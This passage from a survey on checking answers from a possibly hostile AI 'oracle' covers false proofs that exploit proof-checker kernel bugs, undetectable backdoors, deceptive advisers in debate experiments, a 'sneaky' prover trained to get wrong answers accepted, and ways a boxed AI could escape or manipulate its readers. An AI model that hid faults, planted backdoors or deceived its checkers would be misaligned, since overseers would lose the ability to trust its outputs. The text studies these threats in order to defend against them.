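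Requiring approval from a second kernel, written by someone else, would help, but a hostile oracle could still get past both with a single proof that exploited a fault in each. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated error that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

Different kernels can also share a mistake. The notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released in August, describe another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. The developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected it. But lean4lean had the July error, because its author had based the faulty part on the official kernel.

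Adding kernels can also cause more false rejections, since a valid proof fails if any kernel wrongly rejects it. The Lean Kernel Arena, which compares the kernels on test proofs, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject. This order suits an advisee that fears a hostile oracle.

AI systems found several of these faults. In July, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel error that didn't affect comparator, and *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed it. OpenAI's internal models found one of the August errors, and an OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs based on it. The September notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) list three kernel soundness problems found through adversarial testing with AI, though the developers may have already fixed some of them in the earlier releases. Each repair makes the kernel safer, but depends on someone reporting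 the fault. An anti-aligned oracle that found a fault would keep it secret until it was asked a question worth using it on.

Some faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fake proof that gets Lean's blue double tick. The proof extracts a small piece of a text, starting from a position far beyond the text's end. By Lean's logical definition, the result is an empty text, but Lean's compiled code returned the whole original text. Together, the two results prove that an empty text is not empty, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof needs an optional feature that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, and this feature appears in the list of axioms. An advisee who looked only at the tick would be fooled, but one who read the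 list would have a warning. SafeVerify rejects proofs that use the feature.

The lean-zip experiment found a similar problem in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation from lean-zip and had an AI agent attack it with fuzzers, which are programs that generate many unusual inputs. More than 105 million runs found one memory error in the runtime and none in the verified code. When a program asked for nearly the largest amount of memory that a 64-bit number can express, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total was too large to store, so it wrapped round to a tiny number, like a car's mileage counter rolling over to zero. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes for data that could be far longer.

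This error was in every version of Lean 4 up to then. It didn't make the theorem about lean-zip false, because the theorem assumes that the runtime works. But such errors can also threaten proofs, since the official kernel runs on the same runtime. The August release fixed another memory error in the runtime that an attacker could have developed into a proof of a contradiction.

### Unsound computer algebra

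Most people who check mathematics by computer use something less strict than a proof assistant. Computer algebra systems solve equations and integrals, and Sarma and Hay describe them as large collections of algorithms that only appear to be a single system with consistent rules. Consider the equation

$$\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1} = 0.$$

A system that simplifies the fraction before solving will get $x - 1 = 0$ and report $x = 1$. But at $x = 1$ the original fraction is zero divided by zero, so the equation has no solution. Sarma and Hay show a widely used system making this kind of mistake. They also show it giving the integral of $x^n$ as $x^{n+1}/(n+1)$ with no exception for $n = -1$, where the integral is the natural logarithm of $x$.

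Errors in computer algebra systems rarely trouble scientists, who seldom meet the exceptional cases and may recognize a strange result. Sarma and Hay raise the possibility that a superintelligent system could exploit such errors. An oracle that knew which algebra system the person it advises was using could arrange its argument so that a crucial step depended on one of that system's errors.

One suggestion is to mark each proof step that relies on computer algebra and give it a rough confidence level, based on what experts know about the algorithm's weaknesses. This would help more against accidental errors than against an oracle that looks for weaknesses the experts have missed. Building the algebra system inside a proof assistant would give much stronger protection, because the proof assistant would have to prove each simplification. But existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years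 to build, and much of that work would have to be redone.

The advisee can check some answers without trusting the system that produced them. Substituting 1 for $x$ in the equation above shows the division by zero.

### Flaws that no affordable test can find

A perfect specification and a faultless checker don't help if finding the flaw takes too much computation. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that this can happen when someone else trains a machine-learning model. For example, a malicious supplier could plant a backdoor in a classifier that approves or refuses loans. Anyone with the secret key could then change the decision on any application by slightly altering a few details.

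Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier and adds a routine that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the application. If the routine finds one, it reverses the classifier's decision; otherwise, the classifier works normally.

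A bank that can only run the classifier would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If each attempt had a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of success, making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would give about a one in a trillion chance of triggering the backdoor. The proof applies to any classifier, but it assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester is limited to polynomial time. Someone who could read the program might notice the extra routine.

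The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who can see the entire model and its training data. This result covers only certain training methods. In the main one, the trainer uses random numbers to choose many wave-like functions, then learns how much weight to give each. A malicious trainer replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern and trains the model as usual. No polynomial-time test can tell the two sets of numbers apart, assuming that a certain cryptographic problem is hard. The advisee could block this trick by supplying the random numbers itself, if it could also verify that the trainer had used them.

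These results matter to an advisee that asks an oracle for software, but not to one that asks for a list of prime factors, where a backdoor can't be hidden. Someone also has to trigger the backdoor once the advisee is using the model. An oracle that acts only through its answers could do this by including the trigger in a later answer, or by giving the key to someone else.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Their methods draw on a technique for computing a function's value at one point from its values at random points.

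Suppose the correct rule is to multiply by 7, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The advisee knows that the rule multiplies by some fixed number, but not which one. The supplier's model is right everywhere except at 5, where it gives 0 instead of 35. To find the value at 5, the advisee picks a random number, say 20, and asks the model for the values at 25 and 20. The advisee gets 74 and 39, and subtracts to get 35. The supplier can't prepare for this, because each of the two questions, taken separately, is equally likely to be any number.

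If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each such calculation has at most a 2 per cent chance of error. Doing the calculation three times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority result reduces that chance to about 0.1 per cent. As with Fischer's random subsets, the advisee can protect itself without knowing which answers are dangerous.

The method depends on the correct rule having a suitable structure. The paper covers rules that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and a class of rules made up mostly of a few wave-like patterns. Nobody knows whether correct loan decisions follow such a rule. If the rule is very simple, the advisee may be able to learn it from data without the supplier's help. In the example above, one reliable value would be enough to learn it.

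### Tests that reject correct answers

A specification can also require too much. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, which AI companies have used to measure how well their models write code. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the program to fix it, and automatic tests then check the change. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), the tests rejected correct solutions.

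This can happen if a test relies on a detail that the description leaves out. For example, the test may call a new function by a particular name, so a program that does the same job under another name fails. OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for models, so the rate for the full set is probably lower, but the 82 problems alone make up 16 per cent of the full 500.

In terms of the earlier acceptance rule, such tests lower $\alpha$, the chance that a good answer passes, but don't raise $\beta$, the chance that a bad one passes. After a false rejection, the advisee keeps its old program, so it loses the improvement an aligned oracle offered but suffers no new damage. An anti-aligned oracle gains no extra way to do harm.

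The lost benefit can still be large enough that the oracle isn't worth consulting. Suppose the oracle is equally likely to be aligned or anti-aligned, a good answer brings a gain of 10 and a bad one a loss of 1,000, and the check passes 1 in 200 bad answers. If it passes 90 per cent of good answers, the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected loss is 2.5. If it passes only 40 per cent, the expected gain falls to 2, which is less than the expected loss, so the advisee does better to ignore the oracle.

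An aligned oracle that knows what the tests check can avoid some false rejections by choosing a correct solution that also meets their unstated requirements. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that rejects an equally good solution from a model that solved the problem independently.

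## Experiments with honest and dishonest advisers

Automatic tests and proof checkers can check the answers to only some of the questions people would ask an oracle. For many others, the only check is a person who reads the answer, asks about it and decides whether to believe it. Researchers have measured how well this works by giving people a better-informed adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and counting how often they accept that answer.

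In an earlier experiment, the adviser was unreliable but not deliberately deceptive. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people work on hard questions with the help of a language model that made mistakes. Participants did much better with the model than either they or the model did alone. So an adviser that makes mistakes can still help people a lot, though one that chooses its arguments to mislead them is a harder test.

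### One adviser or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a design called consultancy. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge hasn't read. The consultant, an adviser who has read the story, is randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. Michael and colleagues compared consultancy with debate, where a second adviser argues for the other answer.

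Nineteen people at New York University, most of them student debaters, acted as advisers and judges. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. The team collected 413 sessions, including 96 consultancies with a human adviser and 154 debates between people.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, but all the advisers were language models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the judge saw only the most persuasive one. Both people and language models served as judges, and the final phase with people produced 953 judgments. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

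| Study and advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | About 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | About 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The figures for one adviser average over honest and dishonest advice. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time, so the judges were right in 60 per cent of those sessions. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time overall, which implies about 88 per cent with honest consultants. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 74 per cent of the time when the advice was honest and 87 per cent when it was dishonest, because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could often tell it was lying.

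These numbers show when judging is worth the trouble. Let $h$ be the judge's accuracy with honest advice, $e$ the accuracy with dishonest advice and $p$ the probability that the adviser is honest. Someone who always accepts the adviser's answer is right with probability $p$, so judging is better if

$$p\,h + (1-p)\,e > p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{e}{e+1-h}.$$

With $h = 0.88$ and $e = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.83. If more than five advisers in six are honest, the judge would do better to accept every answer, because doubting honest advisers loses more correct answers than catching dishonest ones gains.

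The judges also reported their confidence, which Michael and colleagues scored. A judge who assigned probability $q$ to the right answer scored $\log_2 q$, minus 0.05 for each extra round of questions. A judge who said "50 per cent" and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but −1.24 with a single human adviser. The penalty for about four rounds explains at most 0.2 of that, so even without it, judges with a single adviser would have scored slightly worse than if they had always said "50 per cent". A judge who is 95 per cent sure of a wrong answer loses more than 4 points, so a few such mistakes can outweigh many correct answers.

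The advantage of debate is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 84 and 74 per cent is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), and Michael and colleagues began collecting consultancies about four months after the first debates, with a changing group of participants. But Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with different advisers and judges.

In another test, advisers became more persuasive by choosing their best argument from a larger number of candidates. This made a judge who heard from only one adviser less accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones, but it made a judge who heard a debate more accurate.

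### What the quotation checker can confirm

The judges in both studies had one reliable way to check an argument. Advisers could quote the story, and a program checked whether the quoted words appeared there. Khan and colleagues had the program label each quotation as verified or unverified, and told judges to trust only verified quotations.

The checking is partial because the program can show that a quotation is genuine, but not that the adviser chose it fairly. Suppose the question is whether a captain abandoned his crew. A dishonest adviser can quote the sentence in which the captain leaves on the last shuttle and omit the next page, where he comes back with help. Every quotation passes the program's check, but the judge gets the wrong idea of the story.

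The adviser has a great deal of freedom in choosing what to quote. The stories in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 27,700 characters, or about 110 passages of 250 characters. An adviser could quote 500 characters a round, which is eight passages over the four rounds of a typical session. There are about 400 billion ways to choose eight passages from 110, and all of them would pass the check.

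In 52 per cent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues likewise found that this was the most common cause of error with one adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest debater leaves out. Debates between people revealed less of the story on average than consultancies did (3.5 per cent compared with 5.8 per cent), yet the judges were right more often, so having both sides choose the evidence mattered more than having more of it.

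Debate has a different weakness, because the judge relies on the honest debater to find the right passage. When debates between people ended in a wrong decision, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story 46 per cent of the time. Some judges also stopped too soon. A quarter of the wrong decisions in debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

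Khan and colleagues warn that without a quotation checker, a dishonest adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. They expect debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of verified evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

### When the adviser chooses which answer to defend

In consultancy, half of the advice is wrong by design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also examined "open" consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes. The adviser was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four language models, three of them weaker than the adviser. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, which included mathematics, logic, science and reading comprehension.

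Gemini chose the right answer to 88 per cent of the questions with a source text, 84 per cent of the text-only questions without one and 71 per cent of those with images. The judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the earlier rule for accepting answers, this means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were about equal, and a check that passes good and bad answers equally often provides no information about which are good. A judge like this is usually right with a good adviser, but only because the judge usually agrees with the adviser and the adviser is usually right.

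Judges noticed Gemini's wrong answers far more often when it debated an opponent than when it advised them alone. They also rejected its right answers slightly more often. This trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Kenton and colleagues also compared each method with the judge answering alone. On reading comprehension, where only the advisers had the text, all but the weakest judge did clearly better with debate than alone. On the text-only questions where judge and advisers had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone. Even on reading comprehension, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. These results suggest that an advisee who can get the evidence does better to look at it than to hear advisers argue about it.

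Researchers have since questioned consultancy as a baseline. Kenton and colleagues themselves call it weak, since an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore starts from open consultancy and tests simple ways of helping the judge. But assigned lies are more relevant to someone facing a possibly anti-aligned oracle, because such an oracle would mislead on purpose.

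### Newer trials with judges who already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already held either mainstream or sceptical views. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which the judge heard only one adviser, both groups were more accurate after debate. Among judges with mainstream views who began with a wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent after consultancy and 9.9 per cent after debate.

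*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or heard from one adviser, and then chose again.

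After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With one adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The single adviser argued for the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the other half, so losses from dishonest advice offset any gains from honest advice.

Even 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin, and is far below the 84 and 88 per cent in the earlier debates. The judges' false beliefs and the limit of 100 words per turn probably explain some of the difference. But the judges also had no source text or verified quotations, so they could only compare two confident accounts of a subject they didn't know. This fits Khan and colleagues' warning about debate without verified evidence, although the experiments also differed in their questions, advisers and judges.

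The study included 507 people in five experiments, about a hundred in each. Carro and colleagues say the benefit of debate carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily be due to chance ($p = 1.0$). The best result for people came from combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

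Discussion between judges could also do harm. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed. Adding judges therefore protects an advisee less if the judges all tend to believe the same falsehoods.

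Language models were less consistent judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. An advisee that uses a weaker AI to check a stronger one can't assume that debate will help the weaker AI judge correctly.

Carro and colleagues also summarise other work from 2026. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without a hidden source text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues trained models to win debates before a weaker judge, which improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), whose title states a favourable result, examines whether a critic helps a weaker judge evaluate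 an answer. It compares this with a single adviser and with seeing the answer alone, using subjects where researchers can verify the truth.

### Training a helpful prover and a sneaky one

All these experiments took the adviser as it was, but an adviser can also be trained to give answers that a weaker party can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed doing this with a game between two learning programs, a prover and a verifier. If the prover has to fix its strategy first, the game can settle into a useless outcome, but if the verifier goes first, the game can produce trustworthy messages.

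Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. The prover writes out a solution, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds.

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, so that it learns to give correct ones higher scores.
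2. They train the prover in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier scores highly. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong but still score highly.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round with both models reset.

The sneaky prover is close to an anti-aligned oracle, because the training rewards it for getting bad answers accepted. In early rounds its solutions contained obvious nonsense, but later ones could have a single flaw. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they have to buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution's only error is to give the result of the division as 3.25, which rounds up to four gallons and makes each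 share $100.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate sneaky provers to attack it. When the verifier was about one hundredth the size of the prover, no attack succeeded after the initial round, though each attack was limited to 8,000 training steps. When it was one thousandth the size, some attacks still worked until the fourth round.

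This training risks teaching the verifier to recognize a solution's style instead of checking its mathematics. Most correct solutions in the training material came from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role, so if the two roles differ in style, the verifier can score well by style alone. A tiny program could tell the roles apart almost perfectly in the first round, but by the last round it did no better than chance.

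The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. They first looked at a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. The effect was strongest on problems the prover often got wrong, where a check would have been most useful.

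People judged the solutions of the game's helpful prover faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's and were correct much more often. However, it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It is a measured example of the benefit an advisee loses when an aligned oracle has to be checkable.

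People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that flaws hidden from a small model are also harder for people to find. The evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver focuses on getting the right answer, and a translator turns its solution into something a verifier can check. The training also includes a sneaky translator, which receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the games to several provers or verifiers.

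These methods need problems with known answers. For questions that nobody can yet answer, an advisee would have to train the verifier on easier ones and hope that its skill carried over. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one kind of problem, so they couldn't measure whether it would.

### Deception Chess

Volunteers on the forum LessWrong tried a human version of the chess set-up from Miller and colleagues, which needs a weak player who receives advice, a stronger opponent, and advisers who are stronger still. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which the advised player had three human advisers and played against the chess program Komodo 12. Zane was the honest adviser, and the other two were deceptive. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told each adviser their role privately.

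Having several advisers, rather than the single oracle of Miller and colleagues' original proposal, helps the player because the advisers can dispute each other's suggestions, as in a debate. But the liars here outnumbered the honest adviser, so a player who simply followed the majority would have followed the liars.

The organizers didn't let advisers consult chess engines, because an adviser who only repeats an engine's move can't explain the reasons for it. They also ruled out practice games in which the player could watch the advisers and learn whom to trust, because they wanted to imitate a situation in which people can't test their advisers first.

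Finding enough players at the right levels was difficult, and a handful of games can't show how often deceptive advisers succeed. A more basic problem in one game was that the advised player had trouble with chess notation. One reader argued that a full team of honest advisers would have paused to explain the notation, so if suspicion prevented that, it was a real disadvantage of having dishonest advisers. Another replied that confusion over notation has nothing to do with deception and spoiled the test.

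Both have a point. A player who can't read the notation can't check even a simple line of moves, so losing would be weak evidence about whether a competent player can resist deception. But depriving the player of ordinary help is also part of what a hostile adviser can achieve, because the player has to question the motive behind every interruption, including useful ones.

Other readers discussed which positions would make a fair test. A player can verify a tactical move, such as one that wins a piece in three moves, by working through the replies. Long-term plans are much harder to verify, so deceptive advisers should have the most freedom when recommending them. One reader thought that detailed advice would favour honest advisers, because invented details take more effort and are more likely to contradict one another.

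### How well people resist persuasion

Miller and colleagues assume that the oracle can't overpower the advisee's judgment. When the advisee checks an answer by talking with the oracle, that assumption depends on how well people resist persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

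In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

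The effect also appeared in another experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. An average AI conversation contained about 37 factual claims. At the median length of 14 minutes, a reader had less than 23 seconds to read and check each one. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited the length of its messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

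The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

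This matters for an advisee who hopes to sense when an oracle is lying. But the study measured changes of opinion, often on questions with no agreed right answer, not how often people accept a wrong answer they are trying to check. Being persuaded also cost participants nothing in the opinion experiments and at most £1 in the charity one. Someone who stops the conversation and looks up each important claim should do better than someone who only reads.

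When the researchers followed up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An advisee that can wait before acting may therefore be somewhat safer, though a hostile oracle needs the effect to last only until the decision.

Limiting an oracle to short, slow answers is a simple defence. It reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points without anyone having to work out which claims were false. But the same limit would slow down an aligned oracle with a lot of useful information to give.

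### Advisers far stronger than the judge

In the studies by Michael and Khan, the adviser's main advantage was having read the story. The judges could follow any argument about it, and could have answered the question themselves if they had read it. None of these experiments tests an oracle far more intelligent than its advisee, which might rely on reasoning that the advisee couldn't follow even with all the evidence.

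Kirchner and colleagues came closest, by varying the size of the verifier. Their training worked with verifiers from about a sixtieth to a thousandth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Different settings might have fixed this, but the researchers also suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions at all. Their definition of soundness covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, so a verifier that resists those could still fail against a stronger prover.

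The dishonest advisers could probably have been more deceptive. Companies had trained most of the language models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for models that try to deceive. Michael and colleagues add that their human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies, so dishonest human advisers might be able to exceed their 40 per cent success rate.

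In the consultancy experiments, the questions the adviser lied about were also chosen at random. Suppose a lie succeeds 70 per cent of the time on the harder half of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the easier half. Lies assigned at random will succeed 40 per cent of the time on average, but an oracle that lies only on the harder questions will succeed 70 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues saw a mild version of this even though the adviser did not intend to deceive. Judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers that the adviser had chosen itself than wrong answers that the researchers had assigned, probably because the adviser made its own mistakes on harder questions.

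The researchers could calculate these accuracy figures only because they already knew the answers to their questions. This let them choose judges who lacked some information and measure how often an adviser misled those judges. Nobody could calculate such figures for questions that only the oracle can answer.

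## How much good checkable answers can do

An advisee that can't judge an oracle's advice on hard questions can still limit itself to questions whose answers it can verify, but it then gives up everything else the oracle could have told it. People disagree about how much it loses, because they disagree about how many important questions have checkable answers and about how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one.

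### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a dialogue that a question-answering AI safe enough to trust would be too limited to matter. In it, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob doubts that this would be both safe and useful.

Bob begins with what people lose because of the restriction. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other dangerous AIs. People could get the same protection by asking an oracle to write the genie's program, but that oracle would be no easier to make safe than the genie. A more limited oracle might be a little safer but much less likely to provide enough protection.

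Let $s$ be the probability that a design works without disaster, and $w$ the probability that a working design is enough to protect the world. The design then protects the world with probability $s \times w$. With invented figures, a genie with $s = 0.5$ and $w = 0.6$ succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and an oracle with $s = 0.7$ and $w = 0.2$ succeeds 14 per cent of the time. A nearly harmless machine with $s = 0.99$ and $w = 0.01$ succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time, so the safest of these three designs is the worst choice.

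In this comparison, doing too little counts as a failure because Yudkowsky expects somebody else to build a hostile AI eventually. If nobody else were going to build one, a machine with modest benefits and a 1 per cent risk of disaster would look far better than one with a 50 per cent risk.

Alice then tightens the restrictions step by step.

1. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. Bob replies that people can't foresee every trick open to a much more intelligent machine, which might disturb the radio signal through the currents in its own circuits.
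2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans. Bob replies that it could still manipulate its readers, and might deduce a lot about them from its own code.
3. She cuts each answer to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, because a hostile AI might choose the policy that helps a later hostile AI.
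4. She asks only for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the checker.

Bob accepts that the last design, the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, might work. It is named after the usual axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. As with Christiano's one-bit filter, people never see the proof.

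Bob then calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and says that the machine could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spend most of their time working out which theorems they want. They have almost never been stuck for more than about a week on an exact statement they needed to settle. Alice's machine would put some branches of mathematics decades ahead, but the institute's own work only a week or a month ahead.

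Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest the theorems. Bob objects that this again gives the AI a wide choice of outputs. It could propose a design for an AI, along with a valid proof that the design has some attractive property, and hide a trap in something the theorem doesn't cover.

Bob's estimate comes from one small field, and other fields have many exact questions that nobody has answered. But asking for a design one bit at a time, as in Christiano's scheme, wouldn't help with AI safety until somebody could state exactly what the design must do.

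### Looking for a checkable answer that matters

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky extends the argument from theorems to any output. He claims that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by people before they use it. He reasons that the AI would be worth asking only because it knew something people didn't, such as which series of actions would work, so people could not use their own knowledge to foresee everything those actions would cause.

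People can check some answers they couldn't have found themselves. Someone who has no idea how to factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are its factors. This is harder with a plan whose success depends on how governments, companies and other machines react, because no simple calculation shows whether it will succeed.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replies to Yudkowsky's list. It proposes several uses for an oracle that answers only exactly specified questions, and assesses whether each is possible and whether it would be enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

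| Use | Possible? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding security flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Designing AI that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

None of the four is clearly both possible and sufficient. For nanotechnology, people would need a mathematical description of the devices and of how to make them, and the essay leaves open how hard that would be. For understandable AI, they would ask for the program that scores best on some task among programs simple enough to read. The oracle would have no chance to pick a malicious one, but a program can score well and still be unsafe. The essay also warns that news of such an oracle would probably attract more investment in AI capabilities.

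Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are much more optimistic. Their case rests on how easily a machine can check a proof. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal proofs, has 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They want powerful AIs to prove that every program or action they recommend is safe, and machines to refuse anything without such a proof. Early targets would include computers that outsiders can't break into, privacy systems and critical infrastructure.

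People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also propose that biochemical AIs refuse to produce any design that isn't provably safe for humans, which would require a formal model of how the human body reacts to the design.

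### Is it easier to check than to produce?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano argued that in nearly all research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could get a great deal of research from an AI they don't trust by keeping only the work that passes their checks.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the general rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He traced the intuition to the class NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts. A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false,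 so checking whether it halts means settling the conjecture.

An advisee can get around the problem in Wentworth's example by refusing any program that comes without a proof that it halts. An aligned oracle could supply such a proof for most of the programs people want, so the advisee would lose only the rest. The example rules out a check that is both sound and complete for every program, but a sound check is enough to protect the advisee.

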